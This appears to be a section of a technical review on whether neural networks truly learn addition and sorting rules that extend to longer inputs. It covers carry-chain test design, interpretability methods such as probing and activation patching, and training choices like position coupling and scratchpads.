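When results cluster like this, the average describes hardly any of the networks. An average of 20% might come from one network in five adding correctly while the other four fail. If one in five is the true proportion, there is a 33% chance that five runs will all fail, and it takes 14 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. Reporting every run, or the share of runs that pass some threshold, is more informative than reporting the average.

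Price and colleagues trained each version of the Neural GPU with about 15 seeds on each of 13 tasks, and counted the runs with less than 1% error. Every run of the largest standard version reached that level on the training data, but only 53% did so on much longer inputs. They could not have predicted which runs would work on longer inputs from performance within the training range, even if that performance had been perfect.

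Testers who keep only some of the networks, or only one stage of each network's training, should choose without looking at results on the long sums. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), for example, only networks with more than 97% accuracy on ordinary test sums were then tested on unusual ones. Choosing the stage that does best on long sums would make those sums part of the training.

### Adding structured inputs

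The Neural GPU is the best-known example of a network that does well on long random sums without having learned addition. Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever introduced it in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015), where it added and multiplied binary numbers far longer than those in its training data. A year later, Price and colleagues (Sutskever among them) trained networks that passed a test on long random sums, in which a 100-digit answer with one wrong digit counted as wrong. The networks failed on sums with long carry chains. If Price and colleagues had not tested those sums, they might have concluded that the networks had learned addition.

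Random sums almost never contain such chains. In binary, the networks typically failed when a carry had to travel more than 20 columns, and a carry has only one chance in 2^20, or about one in a million, of travelling 20 columns in a random sum. In decimal, most of the networks looked back only about seven columns. A rule that looks back seven columns would fail on only about one in 240,000 random 100-digit sums, so an ordinary random test would not have revealed the problem.

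Training with more seeds was not a practical fix, because Price and colleagues estimated that it would take about 200 million training runs to find a network that could carry across 1,000 columns.

Multiplication showed the same gap between random and structured inputs. A network with less than 1% error on random 100-digit numbers failed much more often on highly symmetric numbers and on products that required long carries. The failures on one-digit numbers with leading zeros were erratic. One network could not multiply 2 by 1 when each number had 99 zeros in front, but it multiplied 3 by 5 correctly in the same layout. In another test, a network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits.

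To build a sum with a carry chain, a tester chooses digits that sum to at least ten in one column and to nine in each of the next k columns, then fills the remaining columns at random. Increasing k while keeping the length of the numbers fixed separates the effect of the chain from the effect of length.

Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, tested models on 32-digit numbers, the same length as in training. They studied masked diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and can fill in its digits in any order, but normally fill the position where they are most confident first. Kim and No trained small models in several ways, each time on 20,000 sums. One method, which gave extra weight to digits that were already easy for the model, produced a model that got 99.9% of 10,000 ordinary sums exactly right, but only 2.6% of 500 sums with chains of at least 28 columns. These sums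 were no longer than the training sums, so testing rare cases can expose a wrong rule without using longer numbers.

A second method trained the model on partly filled answers in order of confidence. The model then got 99.9% of ordinary sums and 90.8% of the long-chain sums right. When Kim and No made it fill in the units first and work leftwards, it got all the long-chain sums right. A test must therefore keep the way of producing answers fixed, and its result applies to the network and that way of answering together.

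The errors of this second model followed a simple pattern. In 751 cases, it filled in the digit just to the left of a chain before any digit of the chain itself. Each time, it wrote the digit that would be correct if that column received a carry only when its own two digits produced one. The digit was right in the 441 cases where this guess matched the true carry and wrong in the other 310. Random sums would rarely have shown that the model was guessing.

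Sums with long carry chains are not enough to test whether a network tracks carries. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of three saved versions of a language model on several kinds of sum. All three did best on sums in which a carry passed through every column, getting between 96.8% and 100% right. They did worst, at 65.6% to 73.8%, on sums whose digits suggested a long carry but did not produce one. A network that writes zeros whenever it meets a row of columns that sum to nine would do well on long chains without tracking carries. A test can detect this by pairing each long chain with a nearly identical sum in which no carry enters, such as 44,445 + 55,555 with 44,444 + 55,555.

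In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, an earlier paper on their grid-based networks, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) test both random and structured sums. To pass at a given length, a network has to get ten random sums right, plus all 100 sums in which each operand is a single digit repeated, such as 333 + 666. Their decimal network, trained on 225 worked examples with at most three digits, passed at 2,450 digits, where the computer ran out of memory.

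Their repeated-digit sums don't test whether a carry can travel through columns that sum to nine. Every column in such a sum has the same two digits, so either every column produces a carry of its own or none does. The training examples also included all 100 repeated-digit sums with three digits, so the networks had already seen sums of this kind. Ten random sums of 2,450 digits contain enough columns to expose a rule that looks back three columns, but they would miss one that looks back five about 90% of the time. Such a limit may be unlikely in these networks, because they keep a memory as they move from column to column, but adding 1 to a number made entirely of nines would be an easy extra check.

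Networks don't always fail structured tests. *Shattered Compositionality* describes networks trained to add two, three or four numbers below 1,000. The tests included sums with the largest possible carry in every column, sums of numbers that differed only in their last digit, and sums close to a point where the number of digits changes. The networks were generally accurate, though less so when they had more numbers to add.

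### Six language models tested just beyond their training range

Barman and colleagues applied part of this procedure to six pretrained language models with roughly 0.1 to 7 billion weights. They trained each further on 50,000 sums with operands of up to n digits, where n was 6, 15, 20 or 30 depending on the model. The near test used operands of n + 1 and n + 2 digits, and the far test used n + 3 and n + 4. Each test had 2,000 sums, and the scores are exact-match accuracy averaged over three random initialisations.

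They also varied how the models received numbers, and in one case how they produced them:

- In the plain version, the model read and wrote numbers as ordinary text.
- The column version replaced each number in the prompt with a code for its value, supplied the operands' digits already sorted into columns, and used a separate component to write the answer from the units upwards.
- The auxiliary version kept the text but added a numerical code to it, and during training it also rewarded the model for representing things like digit position and carries.
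- The Abacus version, which they tried on one model, used a positional encoding in the style of McLeish and colleagues that helps the model line up the columns.

| Version | Model | n | Up to n digits | n + 1 and n + 2 | n + 3 and n + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | GPT-2 small | 6 | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain | OPT-125M | 6 | 36.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain | SmolLM-135M | 6 | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
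| Plain | Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Plain | Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain | Lucie-7B | 30 | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Column | GPT-2 small | 6 | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Column | OPT-125M | 6 | 100% | 59.0% | 1.5% |
| Column | SmolLM-135M | 6 | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Auxiliary | Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Auxiliary | Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
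| Auxiliary | Lucie-7B | 30 | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |
| Abacus | Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Barman and colleagues' figures show that the plain versions of GPT-2 small, OPT-125M and Qwen3-0.6B were not near ceiling within the training range, although the paper describes all the models that way. GPT-2 small and OPT-125M got only about a third of the short sums right, so their zeros on longer sums are weak evidence of how a learned rule extends. The plain version of Llama-3.2-1B is a better example. If its short sums averaged eight digits, its score of 94.4% means it got about 0.7% of digits wrong. At that rate, it would have got nearly 90% of the 16- and 17-digit sums right, but it got 0.1%. Across the plain versions that had learned short sums well, accuracy collapsed just past n whether n was 6, 15 or 30, which suggests that the training range was the cause.

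The Qwen3-0.6B results show why the far test is useful. The auxiliary version beat the Abacus version within the training range and scored about the same on 21 and 22 digits, but at 23 and 24 digits the Abacus version got more than three times as many sums right. Anyone who saw only the first two scores would have chosen the auxiliary version, even though it extends less well to longer sums.

The three column versions were built on different language models, but their scores were within one percentage point of each other on the near test and even closer on the far test. The component that writes the digits, which all three shared, probably limited their scores.

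The longest test for Qwen3-0.6B was only 24 digits, so the experiment can't show whether the Abacus version's accuracy would have dropped to zero at 25 digits or declined slowly as the sums approached 40 digits. McLeish and colleagues reached 100 digits after training on at most 20, but they used 20 million sums instead of 50,000. Because Barman and colleagues started from pretrained models, n describes only the additional training, and what the models had already learned about reading numbers may have affected the results. They also averaged the scores for the three initialisations, which could conceal one run that did well on longer sums, and they did not include extra sums with long carry chains.

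Barman and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiment doesn't separate two things a longer sum requires of a network, representing a longer number and applying its procedure to more columns. In the column and auxiliary versions, the repeating features of the numerical code cover only the last twelve digits of a number by default, and the rest of the code gives just a rough size and the sign. So when the auxiliary version of Qwen3-0.6B failed on a 23-digit sum, it may have carried wrongly, or it may never have had a clear representation of the leading digits.

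## Looking inside the network for the procedure it uses

A wrong answer to a long sum may not show which part of the task a network failed at, so researchers also examine what happens between the input and the answer. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* compares this to a teacher who asks a pupil to show her working. If the working follows the right method, the teacher concludes the pupil can multiply, even if the pupil has made a slip and has only multiplied short numbers. The post suggests a network's internal workings could be better evidence than its test scores, but only if researchers identify the method correctly and the network uses the same method on long numbers as on short ones.

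### Probing, ablation and intervention

The numbers that a transformer computes for each token are called activations. Unlike the weights, they change from one sum to the next.

A probe is a separate program, usually a linear formula, that predicts some fact about a sum from the activations at one place in the network. Researchers run the network on thousands of sums, record the activations and fit the probe to most of them. If the probe then predicts the last digit of the remaining answers, for example, much more accurately than chance, the activations contain that digit in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't detect.

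Ablation means disabling part of the network, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. If correct answers become wrong, the part was probably necessary for those inputs. If they stay right, either the part was unnecessary or other parts compensated for its loss. Ablation can also cause errors by giving later layers activations unlike any that occurred in training, so researchers often compare its effect with that of disabling other parts of the same size.

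In an intervention, researchers replace activations with values of their choice and check whether the answer changes as they predicted. Activation patching takes the new values from a different input. Suppose a network correctly adds 44,444 + 55,555 and 44,445 + 55,555. A researcher runs it on 44,444 + 55,555 but replaces some activations with those recorded from the other sum. If the answer changes from 99,999 to 100,000, the replaced activations transmit the carry. A successful prediction is better evidence of what a component does than a probe or an ablation, but it applies only to the inputs tested. This result would not show that the same activations could transmit a carry across 30 columns.

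### Two ways of sorting a list

The most detailed comparison of a network's internal procedure with its performance on longer inputs concerns sorting. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to read a list of different whole numbers and write it out from smallest to largest. At each step, the network must find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote. A single attention layer can do this, but the researchers gave each network two. They also left out positional encodings so that longer lists would not involve unfamiliar position codes.

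In most experiments the training lists had 16 numbers, and the networks learned to sort such lists perfectly. Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer from each trained network. Some networks still sorted every list, others got almost none right, and hardly any fell in between. All of them had received the same training data in the same order, so this difference came from their random starting weights. No network could sort without its first attention layer.

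The researchers call a network two-stage if it needs its second attention layer and single-stage if it doesn't. On lists longer than 16, the two-stage networks remained almost perfect, while the single-stage networks became less accurate. These results measure accuracy per token, so the share of whole lists sorted without error may be lower.

The single-stage networks have trouble with numbers that are close together. If 16 numbers come from the range 1 to 256, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is about 15. With 128 numbers it is about 2, and with all 256 every gap is 1. Small gaps are therefore rare at the training length but become more common as lists get longer.

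A single-stage network usually attends most to the correct next number, but it also attends to several slightly larger ones, and later parts of the network have to pick out the right one. About 3.6 numbers receive a substantial share of its attention on 16-number lists, rising to 8.7 on lists eight times as long. In the first attention layer of two-stage networks, the figures are 1.5 and 3.1.

In two-stage networks, the layers partly specialize by the size of the gap. Without their second attention layer, most of these networks still wrote the correct next number whenever the gap was 1, though they could no longer sort whole lists. Gatmiry and colleagues confirmed this specialization by forcing one layer to attend to a wrong number and counting how often the network then wrote that number. At larger gaps, the network almost always did so when they redirected the second layer. When they redirected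 the first layer, along the path that bypasses the second, it sometimes did so at a gap of 1 but hardly ever at a gap of 20.

For gaps of intermediate size, the first layer seems to set an upper limit on the second layer's search. When the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a particular number, the second layer usually attended most to a number between that one and the last number the network had written. This narrower search may explain why, at average gap sizes, the second layer attends most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first.

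Single-stage networks can also fail on short lists if the numbers are consecutive, such as 101 to 116 in a mixed order. In one comparison, networks trained on 32-number lists had to sort 32 consecutive numbers. Two-stage networks made no mistakes, while single-stage ones scored 89%. Gatmiry and colleagues put the expected frequency of such a list in training at 10^−39, so random tests would never include one. Testing on consecutive numbers, like testing addition on long carry chains, could have revealed the fault without longer lists or any inspection of the network. Inspection helps explain why the same networks also fail on long lists.

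Small changes to the size of the starting weights can determine which procedure a network learns. In one set of 100 networks, 26 became two-stage when both layers' starting weights had the same typical size. All 100 did when the second layer's starting weights were 30% larger, and none did when the first layer's were 20% larger.

Networks that use more of their layers don't always extend better to longer lists. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same design to find only the smallest of 16 numbers, with repeats allowed. Again some networks needed their second attention layer and others didn't, but this time the single-stage networks did better on longer lists. The two-stage networks had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. They did better on some lists that contained duplicates, but this did not make up for the other weakness.

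| Task and design | Networks that don't need the second attention layer | Networks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, one attention head per layer | Fail on long lists | Almost perfect on long lists |
| Sorting, two attention heads per layer | Extend to long lists | Extend to long lists |
| Finding the minimum, one head per layer | Extend better | Extend worse |
| Making change with the largest coin that fits, one head per layer | Usually extend worse | Usually extend better |

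An attention head selects which tokens to draw information from, and a layer can have several heads. Sorting networks with two heads per layer generalized to longer lists whether or not they needed the second attention layer. Single-layer networks with two heads did too. The ablation result therefore predicts performance on long lists only for particular designs.

The length of the training lists also matters. Two-stage networks trained on lists shorter than 16 worked on longer lists to varying degrees, but none did so perfectly. Single-stage networks trained on 64-number lists sorted consecutive numbers without error. In the main experiment, needing the second layer is a useful sign because networks that need it can usually handle close numbers. In a different design, a network can handle them without the second layer.

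### Addition on a clock face

Some tasks have no longer inputs on which two algorithms could give different answers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on addition modulo 59, where the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. The operands run from 0 to 58, and each is a single token with its own learned representation. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can test them all. The network has no token for 59 or any larger number, so a rule that differs from modular addition only on those numbers would never give a wrong answer.

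Many of these networks place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. One algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock, adds the angles of the two operands and reads off the number at the resulting angle. A network has only the points' coordinates, which are cosines and sines, so it adds angles using identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

This requires it to multiply a coordinate of one operand by a coordinate of the other, which attention makes possible.

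The other algorithm, the pizza, averages the two points instead. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the point halfway between 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8. Both pairs add to 4 on the clock, and because 2 and 8 are opposite each other, both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza. The network only needs to find which slice contains the midpoint.

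The pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is not on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

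The two algorithms predict different internal scores for the same answer. If w is the angle between successive numbers, the score for a candidate answer c is

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

In the pizza algorithm, the score for the correct answer depends on the difference between the two numbers being added. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in a network whose attention was fixed and uniform, but not in one with ordinary attention. When they isolated each of the first network's main circles in turn, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

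Both networks were perfectly accurate, so their answers alone could not have shown which algorithm each used. The two algorithms don't cover all the networks, however. Only 34% of the perfectly accurate one-layer networks in the main experiments arranged the numbers in clean circles, and Zhong and colleagues did not analyse the others in detail. Gatmiry and colleagues cite later work arguing that some apparently different algorithms for modular addition are versions of the same one.

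### How language models add short numbers

Ordinary addition involves modular addition, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers being added. A network can represent a number's last digit as a position on a circle with ten places, and its last two digits as a position on a circle with a hundred. Researchers call these repeating representations Fourier features. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that language models rely on them when they add.

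Position on a circle doesn't give a number's size, since 68 and 168 fall at the same point on a circle that repeats every hundred. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a kind of helix, which combines a repeating position on a circle with a steady rise. They propose that the models add with a version of the clock algorithm. One of the models, GPT-J, gets only 80.5% of two-digit sums right, according to a summary by IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics. The summary leaves open whether the mechanism works beyond the training range.

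Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues give a less orderly account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They examined four language models, including GPT-J, but concentrated on Llama3-8B. Llama3-8B reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so they chose problems whose operands and answers stay within that limit. They kept only the problems that the model got right.

Researchers located the relevant components by activation patching. For example, they ran the model on 226 − 68, replaced one component's output with its output for 21 + 17, and measured how far the probabilities shifted towards the answer to 21 + 17. They found that a few attention heads bring the operands and the operator together at the last position, where later layers work out the answer. A probe could read the answer there from layer 16 onwards.

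A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task. Nikankin and colleagues checked that they had found most of the circuit by replacing the activations of all other components with averages. The circuit alone preserved 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the model's score for the correct answer.

About 200 neurons (single activation values) in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough to produce correct answers. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or falls within a certain range. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

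They tested this by ablation, disabling all the neurons that responded to each kind of pattern in turn and giving the model problems where that pattern applied. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on problems where the pattern did not apply. The model could still solve many of the affected problems, partly because other kinds of neurons also raised the score of the right answer.

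This account is compatible with Fourier features, since a neuron that responds to even numbers could detect evenness from a circle with two places. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as part of the mechanism. But they defined the categories of pattern by inspection, which they acknowledge may impose human concepts on the model. They also say that models that process numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

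It isn't clear what a bag of heuristics implies for long sums. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 cannot directly determine a 12-digit answer. But Llama3-8B has to split a 12-digit number into several tokens, and it might use the same neurons for each part. It would then need a way to carry from one part to the next, which numbers that fit into a single token never require. The experiments therefore don't show whether the model has a general method for long numbers. If it does, the heuristics could be how it performs one step.

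In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They describe the model as adding through parallel pathways, one of which roughly estimates the sum while another determines its last digit. An online review of the paper describes one feature (a pattern of activation that researchers can interpret) that is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The feature promotes answers ending in 5, like an entry in a table of one-digit sums.

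That entry is correct for operands of any length, but the last digit is the easiest part of a long sum because no carry can affect it. An estimate precise enough to settle the remaining digits of a two-digit sum would leave most digits of a 20-digit sum undetermined, so applying the same two pathways to larger numbers would not be enough. Anthropic also says that its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model, so the model may have pathways for longer sums that the researchers did not find.

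### A readable last digit and failed long sums

Barman and colleagues used probes to test whether better internal information about a sum improves performance on long sums. They compared plain Llama-3.2-1B with the auxiliary version, which received numerical codes alongside the text.

They ran both versions on 12,000 sums with operands from 0 to 999 and recorded the activations at the point where the answer begins. They then fitted linear probes to three quarters of these activations. On the other quarter, the probes predicted the remainder when the sum is divided by 2, 5, 10 and 100. The remainder after dividing by 10 is the sum's last digit.

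| Sum divided by | Expected from guessing | Plain version | Auxiliary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 25.4% | 95.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 12.7% | 84.8% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.4% | 9.6% |

The last digit of the sum was barely readable in the plain version but usually readable in the auxiliary version. The auxiliary version still failed on nearly all 18- and 19-digit sums, just beyond its 15-digit training range. Barman and colleagues conclude that better internal access to numerical information is not enough to make a model add longer numbers reliably.

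Despite its low figure, the plain version must have computed last digits somewhere, because it got most sums in its training range exactly right. The digit may have been present in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the model may have computed it later, since it writes the last digit last. The last two digits together were hard to read even in the auxiliary version, which got nearly all sums in its training range right.

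The probes also covered only operands below 1,000, while the failures occurred at 16 digits and beyond. The probes therefore can't show whether the last digit of the sum was still readable when the answer was wrong. If it was, the fault lay in another column or in writing out the answer. Otherwise, the model may have lost track of the operands. Fitting the probes on short sums and applying them unchanged to 16-digit sums would help decide between these explanations.

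### When a circuit found on short inputs carries over

A circuit that researchers find on short sums is good evidence about longer ones if the network handles longer sums just by repeating the same steps, and if the components that perform those steps still work on the inputs they receive in longer sums. Column addition could meet both conditions, but researchers have to check a particular network on longer sums to see whether it does.

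*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) studied networks that learned one task on short inputs and a related task on longer ones. In most cases, the ability to handle longer inputs transferred better to the first task at stages of training when the attention patterns on the two tasks were more alike. This suggests that the tasks shared a mechanism, but a correlation doesn't show that the shared patterns caused the improvement.

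Repeating an intervention on longer inputs is a more direct test. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) did this with looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers several times. The networks were trained on inputs of length 12 or less to follow chains of relations between entities, as one might go from a person to her employer and then to the employer's city. The researchers identified a signal that seems to distinguish relations still to be followed from those already used. When they replaced it with the signal for a used relation at step 14 of inputs of length 20, the network took the correct step only 9.4% of the time. The network therefore still relied on this signal at a step beyond any in its training.

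A network can reuse the same components and still add incorrectly. The Neural GPU applies the same update at every position by design, but most of the networks that Price and colleagues trained on decimal addition lost carries that had to pass through many digits.

This kind of failure is less likely if each step produces an exact result, because small errors can't accumulate. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) describes tiny transformers that evaluate nested logical operations exactly. Their attention either selects a token completely or ignores it, and their other layers work as lookup tables. The researchers first set the weights by hand to show that such a network can handle any depth of nesting. Networks of the same form, trained from random weights, also learned to do this and were perfectly accurate on longer inputs. Finding components like these in a network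 that adds would give researchers more reason to expect it to work on longer numbers than finding attention that only favours the correct column.

In most transformers, attention is a matter of degree, and a longer input can weaken it even if the network's procedure stays the same. An attention head gives each token a score and divides its attention in proportion to e raised to that score. If the correct token scores m points more than each of n competing tokens, it receives a share of

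e^m / (e^m + n).

With a margin of m = 5, the correct token gets 91% of the attention when there are 15 competitors, but only 37% when there are 255. Its share falls below half at about 150 competitors. The competitors in a real network don't all have the same score, and their scores may change as the input grows. Still, researchers can measure the margin on short inputs, estimate the length at which attention will become too weak, and test the network at that length.

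## Training choices that carry addition to longer numbers

A network that fails on longer sums may be lining up the wrong digits, losing carries or stopping in the wrong place. To prevent these faults, researchers have changed how they write the sums, how the network represents position, which intermediate steps it learns to produce and how its layers work. Most of these changes make a particular rival rule harder to learn or remove an advantage it had over addition.

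### Writing the units first

Writing the answer backwards not only reduces the number of examples a network needs but also helps with long carries, because the network can work out each carry from the column it has just finished. Suppose a column contains the digits a and b, and the network has written s as the answer digit. If c is the carry into the column and C the carry out of it, both 0 or 1, then a + b + c = s + 10C, so

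a + b − s = 10C − c.

A network that writes the answer from the ones digit up can detect a carry out of the previous column by adding that column's two digits and subtracting the answer digit it wrote there. The result is 0 or −1 if there is no carry, and 9 or 10 if there is one. In 44,445 + 55,555, the digits in the tens column sum to nine, so whether they produce a carry into the hundreds depends on the ones column. But the network has already written 0 in the tens place, and 4 + 5 − 0 = 9, so there is a carry. A network that works this way never has to look back more than one column, even in a chain of a hundred carries.

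If the network writes the leftmost digit first, it has no finished columns to work from, so it has to account for every column to the right at once. The short-carry rule uses only a few of those columns, so it is much simpler, and it is still right on nearly all random sums.

*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* compares writing the units first with writing the leftmost digit first, in networks trained on sums of 1 to 40 digits. Writing the units first worked better with all four ways of encoding position the researchers tested. The best of these was FIRE, which adjusts attention using a learned function of the distance between two tokens, relative to the length of the text so far. With FIRE, even networks that wrote the leftmost digit first could add numbers well over 40 digits long, but their accuracy declined beyond 60 digits. The researchers suspect that longer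 carries caused the decline.

Even when the digits are reversed, the network still has to learn which digits to add together. When the same researchers trained networks on 10-digit sums and tested them on 11-digit sums, the networks often added digits next to the correct ones. Writing the two digits of each column side by side didn't help, because the networks then made the same kind of mistake about positions in the answer.

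### Labels that line up the digits

Index hints are letters written in front of the digits, so 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1. The network can find the digits it needs by matching letters, which makes it less likely to learn a rule based on distances that change as the numbers get longer. In training, the hints for each sum are consecutive symbols from an ordered list of 102, starting at a random point. Together, short training sums therefore cover the whole list, including all the symbols a 100-digit sum needs.

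In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, the best of ten networks trained on sums of at most 40 digits got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. These networks used the FIRE position encoding, index hints (letters that mark each digit's place) and answers written units digit first. Without the hints, none of the four position encodings tested worked on longer sums, and two did badly even at 40 digits. However, the hints roughly double the length of each sum, and the network has to produce the letters in the answer as well as the digits.

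Abacus embeddings are positional encodings that mark each digit's place within its number. McLeish and colleagues write every number with the units digit first and give each place a learned code, so all units digits share one code, all tens digits another, and so on. If the units code were always number 1, training on 20-digit operands would leave the codes for columns beyond the 20th almost untrained. McLeish and colleagues therefore start from a random code between 1 and some maximum k during training, and from 1 during testing.

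The value of k limits the length of the numbers the network can add. With 20-digit operands and k = 101, the highest code that an operand uses in training is 101 + 19 = 120. Five networks trained this way got at least 95% right when tested on sums of up to 120 digits. In other experiments, with larger k and operands of 30 or 40 digits, the codes went past 200, but the networks had trouble with the highest ones, which occur least often in training.

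Random starting points alone are not enough. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) tried them with an ordinary absolute encoding. Training then covered all the positions needed for longer sums, but the networks still did badly on those sums. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports that on other tasks, random shifts in position improved performance on longer inputs but did not make it perfect. Unfamiliar positions are therefore only part of the problem. The absolute encoding also lacked a common label for digits in the same column.

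Position coupling, which Cho and colleagues developed independently of Abacus embeddings, provides such labels. Their example is 653 + 49 = 702. They pad the numbers with zeros and reverse only the answer, so the network sees 653+049=2070. If the random starting label is 6, the labels are:

| Column | First number | Second number | Answer | Shared label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
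| Tens | 5 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 6 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Thousands | none | none | 0 | 5 |

The plus and equals signs both get label 9. Suppose the network has written 2 and 0 and now needs the hundreds digit. The operand digits labelled 6 are 6 and 0, which sum to 6. The three digits labelled 7 determine whether to add a carry. They are 5 and 4 in the operands and 0 in the answer, and 5 + 4 − 0 = 9, so there is a carry and the hundreds digit is 7. Each answer digit depends on at most five digits with two neighbouring labels, however long the numbers are.

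Cho and colleagues found signs of this division of labour in a one-layer network with two attention heads, trained on sums of up to five digits. On six-digit sums, one head attended to the two operand digits in the current column, and the other to the three digits that determine the carry. Attention patterns show only where a network draws information from, so they are weaker evidence than an intervention would give. However, these patterns closely match those in a network that Cho and colleagues designed by hand to add correctly.

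With position coupling, networks trained on longer numbers could also add longer numbers. Cho and colleagues counted a network as successful at a given length if the median exact-match accuracy over eight runs was above 95%. One-layer networks trained on up to 10 digits succeeded at up to 70 digits, those trained on up to 20 succeeded at up to 135, and those trained on up to 30 succeeded at up to 200, the longest length tested. In a separate experiment, training on up to 160 digits gave strong results at 500 digits, but training on up to 40 or 80 did not.

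There are two reasons for caution about these figures. Cho and colleagues kept the version of each network with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums, so the long sums influenced which networks they tested. Also, a network could meet the 95% threshold on random sums with some short-carry rules. A rule that looks back four columns would fail on only about 0.9% of random 200-digit sums. The attention patterns suggest that the small network didn't use such a rule, but sums with long carry chains would test this directly.

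Networks with one to five layers performed about equally well when trained on up to 30 digits, but those with six layers did slightly worse. Cho and colleagues suspect that the larger networks more easily learn shortcuts that work only within the training range.

When a sum has more than two numbers, a network also has to find the one to add next. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) trained the network to write a running total after each number. For 57 + 48 + 96, the totals are 0, 57, 105 and 201, each written backwards. Every token has two labels, one for its column and one that matches each number with the running total it is added to. At each step the network only has to add one number to the latest total, however many numbers there are.

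The networks trained on sums of 2 to 10 numbers, each with 1 to 10 digits. With both kinds of label, median exact match was at least 90% for sums of up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits. Networks that wrote the same running totals but used FIRE positional encoding or none failed completely on sums of 13 numbers with 13 digits each. Writing out the steps was therefore not enough when the network had trouble locating the digits for each step.

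### Writing out every step

Running totals are one kind of scratchpad, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, use a more detailed scratchpad based on the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that changes one symbol at a time on a tape. In this scratchpad, called a Turing program, each line copies the previous line with a few small changes.

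For 4324 + 139, the network marks the digits it is adding by replacing them with letters, where a stands for 0, b for 1 and so on up to j for 9. It then writes the carry and the answer so far, and drops the used digits from the next line:

| Remaining operands | Calculation | Carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 432e+13j | 4 + 9 = 13 | 1 | 3 |
| 43c+1d | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 | 0 | 63 |
| 4d+b | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 | 463 |
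| e+^ | 4 | 0 | 4463 |

The symbol ^ shows that the second number has no digits left. A network that follows the format doesn't need the short-carry rule, because the carry is always written down. The digits to add are always the last ones remaining, so the network doesn't have to count columns either.

The network does have to copy long lines correctly, so Hou and colleagues used Hard-ALiBi, which restricts some attention heads to the nearest few tokens and gives the others no positional information. Earlier work had shown that networks with this encoding can copy text much longer than any they were trained on. After training on operands of 2 to 50 digits, a network with this encoding and scratchpad got 98% of 100-digit sums right.

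Earlier results with scratchpads were mixed. Hou and colleagues cite several studies in which scratchpads did not significantly improve performance on longer inputs. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* reports better results when a scratchpad is combined with a preference for recent tokens, which favours solutions that repeat one step. Scratchpads also make the output much longer. A Turing program for adding two 100-digit numbers takes roughly 15,000 tokens, whereas a direct answer takes about 100.

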